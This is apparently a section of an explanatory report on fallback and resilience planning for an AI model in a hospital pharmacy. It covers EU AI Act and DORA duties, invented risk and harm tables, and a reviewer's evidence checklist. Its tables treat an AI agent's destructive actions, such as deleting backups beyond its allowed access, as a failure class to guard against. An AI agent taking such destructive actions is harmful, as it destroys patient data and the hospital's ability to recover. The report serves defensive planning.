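Many organisations are not ready for even a simple drill. Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) reports on a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in the result. Research is also at an early stage. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate AI agents.

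### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Their makers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article's paragraph on resilience neither prescribes a method nor requires a fallback to be independent of the primary system. The Act's explanatory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describe fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. A pharmacy model could therefore have a fail-safe plan that stops it and holds every prescription, leaving patients waiting.

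Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products, so the later date probably applies if the pharmacy's model is a medical device. That could change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would also amend the Act's list of product laws.

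The rules do not apply to a system already in use on the relevant date until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those of a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Financial firms have stricter and more detailed duties under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), though some of its rules exempt the smallest firms. DORA doesn't apply to hospitals, but it is a useful model for them.

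| What DORA requires of a financial firm | What the pharmacy could do |
|---|---|
| Test continuity plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to a critical system, including a switch to the redundant capacity | Repeat the drills after each change of model or provider |
| Restore backups on systems that are physically and logically separate from the original | Use an empty account at another provider |
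| Have independent people do the testing, from inside or outside the firm | Choose testers who did not design the fallback |
| Have exit plans for critical services and test them sufficiently | Run for a week as if the first provider's contract had ended |
| Check before signing whether several contracts lead to one provider or to closely connected ones | Ask whether both model developers rent the same data centre |

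The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) also requires tests to challenge the assumptions behind the plan. The tests must show that critical functions can run on the redundant systems for a sufficient time and that normal service can be restored. Where relevant, firms must consider a supplier's insolvency and political risks in the supplier's country. Recovery plans must also consider insider attacks, the absence of key staff, and a service whose quality "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". The last scenario matters most for AI, because a test that only switches systems off can't reproduce a decline in quality.

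Neither Article 15 nor these DORA rules require anyone to measure how often two models make the same mistake. A bank could pass a yearly switchover test even if both models misread the same contracts.

### The pharmacy's designs compared

To compare its options, the hospital multiplies the number of events a year in each failure class by the chance that the cover fails, which gives the number of uncovered events. An event is uncovered if prescriptions stop, wrong answers go unnoticed or data are lost for good. All the figures are invented.

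The hospital starts with its original design, which uses one provider and one cloud account. It then considers a second provider, followed by an on-site program that enforces dose limits and backups in a separate account. Each table cell shows the chance that cover fails, then the number of uncovered events per year.

| Failure class | Events a year | Original design | With a second provider | Also with dose limits and separate backups |
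|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | 12 | 0.8: 9.6 | 0.1: 1.2 | 0.01: 0.12 |
| Shared cloud failure | 1 | 1.0: 1.0 | 0.9: 0.9 | 0.05: 0.05 |
| Silent fall in quality | 2 | 0.6: 1.2 | 0.6: 1.2 | 0.3: 0.6 |
| Destructive action | 0.2 | 1.0: 0.2 | 1.0: 0.2 | 0.05: 0.01 |
| Supplier withdrawal | 0.3 | 1.0: 0.3 | 0.1: 0.03 | 0.01: 0.003 |
| **Total** | | **12.3** | **3.5** | **0.78** |

The second provider removes nearly nine uncovered events a year, almost all of them outages. It doesn't help with silent drops in quality, which never trigger the switch, or with destructive actions, since the backups are still in the same account. It barely helps with shared cloud failures, because in this example both providers usually depend on the same cloud.

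The on-site program needs no outside service, so it can keep working through an outage, a cloud failure or a withdrawal. It also gives some warning of a silent fall in quality, because staff will notice if it blocks more doses than usual. But silent falls still account for 0.6 of the remaining 0.78 events, so adding nightly test prescriptions and planted errors would help more than buying a third provider. If these tests reduced the chance that a fall goes unnoticed from 0.3 to 0.1, the total would drop to 0.38 events.

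The total of 0.78 depends on a generous definition of cover, because during an outage the on-site program checks only doses and misses most other kinds of error. If the hospital decided that dose checks alone don't count as cover for an outage, a cloud failure or a withdrawal, the total would be 2.7. The hospital has to define cover before it looks at the results.

### Counting harm instead of events

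Counting uncovered events gives a two-hour outage the same weight as the loss of every patient record. Suppose the hospital instead rates the harm of each uncovered event relative to that of one uncovered provider outage. These ratings are also invented.

| Failure class | Harm per event | Original design | With a second provider | Also with dose limits and separate backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
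| Provider outage | 1 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Shared cloud failure | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Silent fall in quality | 20 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Destructive action | 200 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Supplier withdrawal | 50 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| **Yearly harm** | | **90.6** | **68.5** | **14.4** |

The second provider cuts the number of uncovered events by 71% but the harm by only 24%. Destructive actions, the rarest class, cause the most harm in the original design.

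This affects what the hospital should do first. Moving the backups to a separate account, with no other change, would reduce the harm from 90.6 to 52.6, even though it would reduce the count only from 12.3 to 12.1. Adding the second provider alone would reduce the harm only to 68.5 and would probably cost much more.

### Varying the guesses

The hospital knows some of these figures better than others. It can count provider outages in its own logs, but the chance that cover fails is mostly a guess. For each guess, the hospital can check whether a different value would change a decision.

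On its own, a second provider reduces the yearly harm by 22.1. Separate backups prevent 0.19 uncovered destructive actions a year (0.2 × 0.95), so they do more good if one such loss is worse than about 116 outages (22.1 ÷ 0.19). Ratings of 150 and 300 both favor the backups, so the hospital doesn't need to know which is right. But it does need to know how often destructive actions happen. If they occur once in ten years instead of once in five, the backups reduce the harm by only 19, and the second provider comes out slightly ahead. Even then, the backups may be the better first step because of their price.

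For the full design, the hospital can set a low and a high value for each chance and work out the harm again.

| Failure class | Chance that cover fails (low, guess, high) | Yearly harm (low, guess, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.6 |
| Shared cloud failure | 0.02, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.04, 0.1, 1 |
| Silent fall in quality | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 8, 12, 24 |
| Destructive action | 0.02, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.8, 2, 20 |
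| Supplier withdrawal | 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.08, 0.15, 1.5 |
| **Total** | | **9, 14.4, 47.1** |

If every high value is right, the full design still does less harm than the second provider alone (47.1 against 68.5), but the benefit of the additions falls from 54 to 21. A hospital that would pay for the additions even at the smaller benefit can go ahead, but one that would pay only for the larger benefit needs better evidence first.

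What to improve next is less certain. At the guessed values, silent falls in quality cause most of the remaining harm, but destructive actions would cause more if the separate backups failed more than 30% of the time. Nine restore drills without a failure would rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, provided the drills resemble real losses. Showing that the rate is no higher than the guessed 5% would take 59 such drills, or nearly five years of monthly drills, but the hospital doesn't need that much precision to decide what to improve.

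The guess of 0.01 for provider outages assumes that the two fallbacks fail independently. It supposes that the second provider fails to cover one outage in ten, and that the on-site program fails in one in ten of those cases. But both may need the patient record system and the hospital's internal network. If the program fails in half of the cases where the second provider does, the chance that both fail is 0.05, and outages leave as many uncovered events as silent falls do, though they would still cause far less harm.

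Real outages can also correct the guesses. The hospital has twelve a year and should record whether the second provider took over each time. If the chance that it fails to take over is 0.1, four or more failures in a year would happen only about 3% of the time, so a year with that many means 0.1 is probably too low.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who has to approve the design should ask for records, not assurances.

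| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The two providers are separate | Written answers from both about their clouds, data centres and networks | The answers cover only the companies that the hospital pays |
| The switch works | A drill log that shows what staff blocked, when, and how many requests failed | Every drill took place at night |
| The models make different mistakes | Counts of the primary's errors and of those that the second model also made | The evidence is a separate accuracy score for each model |
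| The monitor catches errors | Monthly results on planted errors, including misses and false alarms | The planted errors never change |
| No agent can reach the backups | A recent export of everyone and everything that can delete each copy | Someone drew up the list from memory |
| Staff can restore the service | A timed record of a restore into an empty account, with the checks that followed | The only record is that the backup program finished |
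| The hospital can replace a supplier | A signed contract, its notice period, the reserved capacity and test results for the replacement | The replacement has only made an offer |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The source and range of each estimate, and the name of whoever accepted the result | The assessment gives a single total |

Each piece of evidence needs a date and a list of what has changed since, because a new model version, prompt or credential can invalidate the results of an earlier drill. The reviewer should also look for failures in the records. A fallback that failed two drills and passed after repairs is more convincing than one with a perfect record, because its drills were evidently hard enough to expose faults.

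When evidence for a failure class is missing, the reviewer can set the chance that cover fails to 1 and recalculate. For example, if the hospital has never tried to restore from its separate backups, the calculated yearly harm of the full design rises from 14.4 to 52.4. The reviewer should then withhold approval until someone has done a trial restore.
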